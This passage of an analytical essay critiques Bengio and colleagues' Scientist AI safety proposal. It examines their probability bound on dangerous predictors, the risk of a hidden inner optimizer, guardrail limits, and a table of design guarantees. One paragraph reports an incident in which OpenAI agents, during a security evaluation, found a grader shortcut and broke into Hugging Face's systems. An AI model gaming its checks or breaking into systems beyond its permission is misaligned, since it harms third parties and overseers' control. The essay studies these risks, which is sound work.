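For the errors that remain, Bengio and colleagues argue from rarity. They call a predictor dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would raise the chance of a specified harm by more than an agreed amount. They group predictors by their level of loss and define two quantities. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of loss among randomly initialized networks. C is the most by which training can multiply that share at a given level. Then

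probability that training yields a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

If R were one in a billion and training raised the share at most a thousandfold, the probability would be at most one in a million. The proof takes only a few lines, but the bound is useful only if C and R are small.

The argument that R is small starts from the idea that serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. In one example, a guardrail monitors a mental-health chatbot, and severe harm requires it to misjudge 100 turns of conversation with each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors would make any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share of predictors that would make all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio similarly argues that goal-directed predictors fill an exponentially small part of the space of possible predictors.

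Bengio and colleagues present the chatbot figure as an illustration, and their theorem doesn't assume independence, but the size of R depends heavily on that assumption. All of a network's answers come from the same weights, so one misconception can affect thousands of them. If one predictor in a million treats emotional dependence as harmless and therefore misjudges all 10,000 turns, R is at least one in a million, even if that predictor has no hidden goal.

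C is just as uncertain. The paper expects training to concentrate on dangerous predictors only by accident, because training contains no signal that favors harm. But trained networks differ from random networks with the same loss in ways that nobody has cataloged, and internal search may be one of these differences. The paper acknowledges that neither R nor C can be computed in practice. Researchers could refute a claimed value of R by finding many dangerous predictors at one level of loss, but failing to find any wouldn't establish that R is small. Random networks also almost never predict well, so sampling them reveals little about the low levels of loss that a useful Predictor would reach.

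The paper argues that an inner optimizer would still have to produce a coordinated pattern of wrong answers, so the bound covers it along with every other cause of such a pattern. The Explainer should also make hidden reasoning easier to notice, because the statements it proposes feed into the final answer. Bengio and colleagues concede that an optimizer in the Predictor's weights might give coherent explanations while distorting the answers that matter for safety. They rely on such a pattern having a high loss, but the million-question example shows that this is true only if training gives those questions enough weight.

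Even with a perfect posterior, safety requires a further assumption, because many individually acceptable answers can add up to an unacceptable risk. If 500 published answers each raise the log-odds of a disaster by 0.01, which is below the guardrail's limit, and the effects add, the log-odds rise by 5. This multiplies the odds by about 148 and turns a chance of one in 10,000 into about 1.5%. The analysis assumes that the total stays within bounds, which designers must establish for each use.

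*An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero's press release for the paper, presents the paper as a formal safety case. That description fits the theorem better than the whole proposal, since the paper itself separates what it proves from assumptions it supports with informal arguments. The paper also excludes from its scope deliberate misuse, honest mistakes due to limited data or computation, and the safety of any agent that people build around the Predictor.

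Lu and Bengio treat the Scientist AI as one layer of protection, alongside limits on permissions, independent checks and human approval. They discuss a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, during a security evaluation. The evaluation's scoring rule was short and exact, but it did not determine what the trained agents pursued. The grader checked only whether a submitted code was correct. The agents had found a shortcut to the correct codes, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to get past a stricter check that didn't exist.

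### What each design guarantees

The table separates objectives that people wrote from those that training produced. The guarantees in the first five rows hold for any weights, but the guarantee in the last row depends on training having reached its optimum, so it is not safety by construction in the same sense.

| Design | Objective | What the design guarantees | Conditions | What it leaves open |
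|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact solver | Hand-specified | The best answer under the formula | Correct code and a problem small enough to solve | Whether the formula matches the world and what people want |
| Cap on an action | Hand-specified | The system never exceeds the cap | Correct code and working hardware | Harm that is possible within the cap |
| Guardrail over a learned world model | Hand-specified, but applied to learned predictions | Every chosen plan passes the guardrail according to the model | A strict limit, and a planner that checks every action | Whether the predictions are true, and what happens after the planning horizon |
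| Written solver over a learned score | Learned | A known number of steps and candidates | Correct code | Scores of unfamiliar answers, and any search inside the scoring network |
| One-pass network | None stated | A fixed limit on computation in each pass | The network's outputs don't become its inputs | What the network computes within that limit |
| Scientist AI | Posterior defined by a written rule; a trained network approximates it | Answers equal to the posterior, with no room for a hidden goal to change them | Training reaches the exact optimum | Errors at finite computation, a wrong or manipulated posterior, and misuse |
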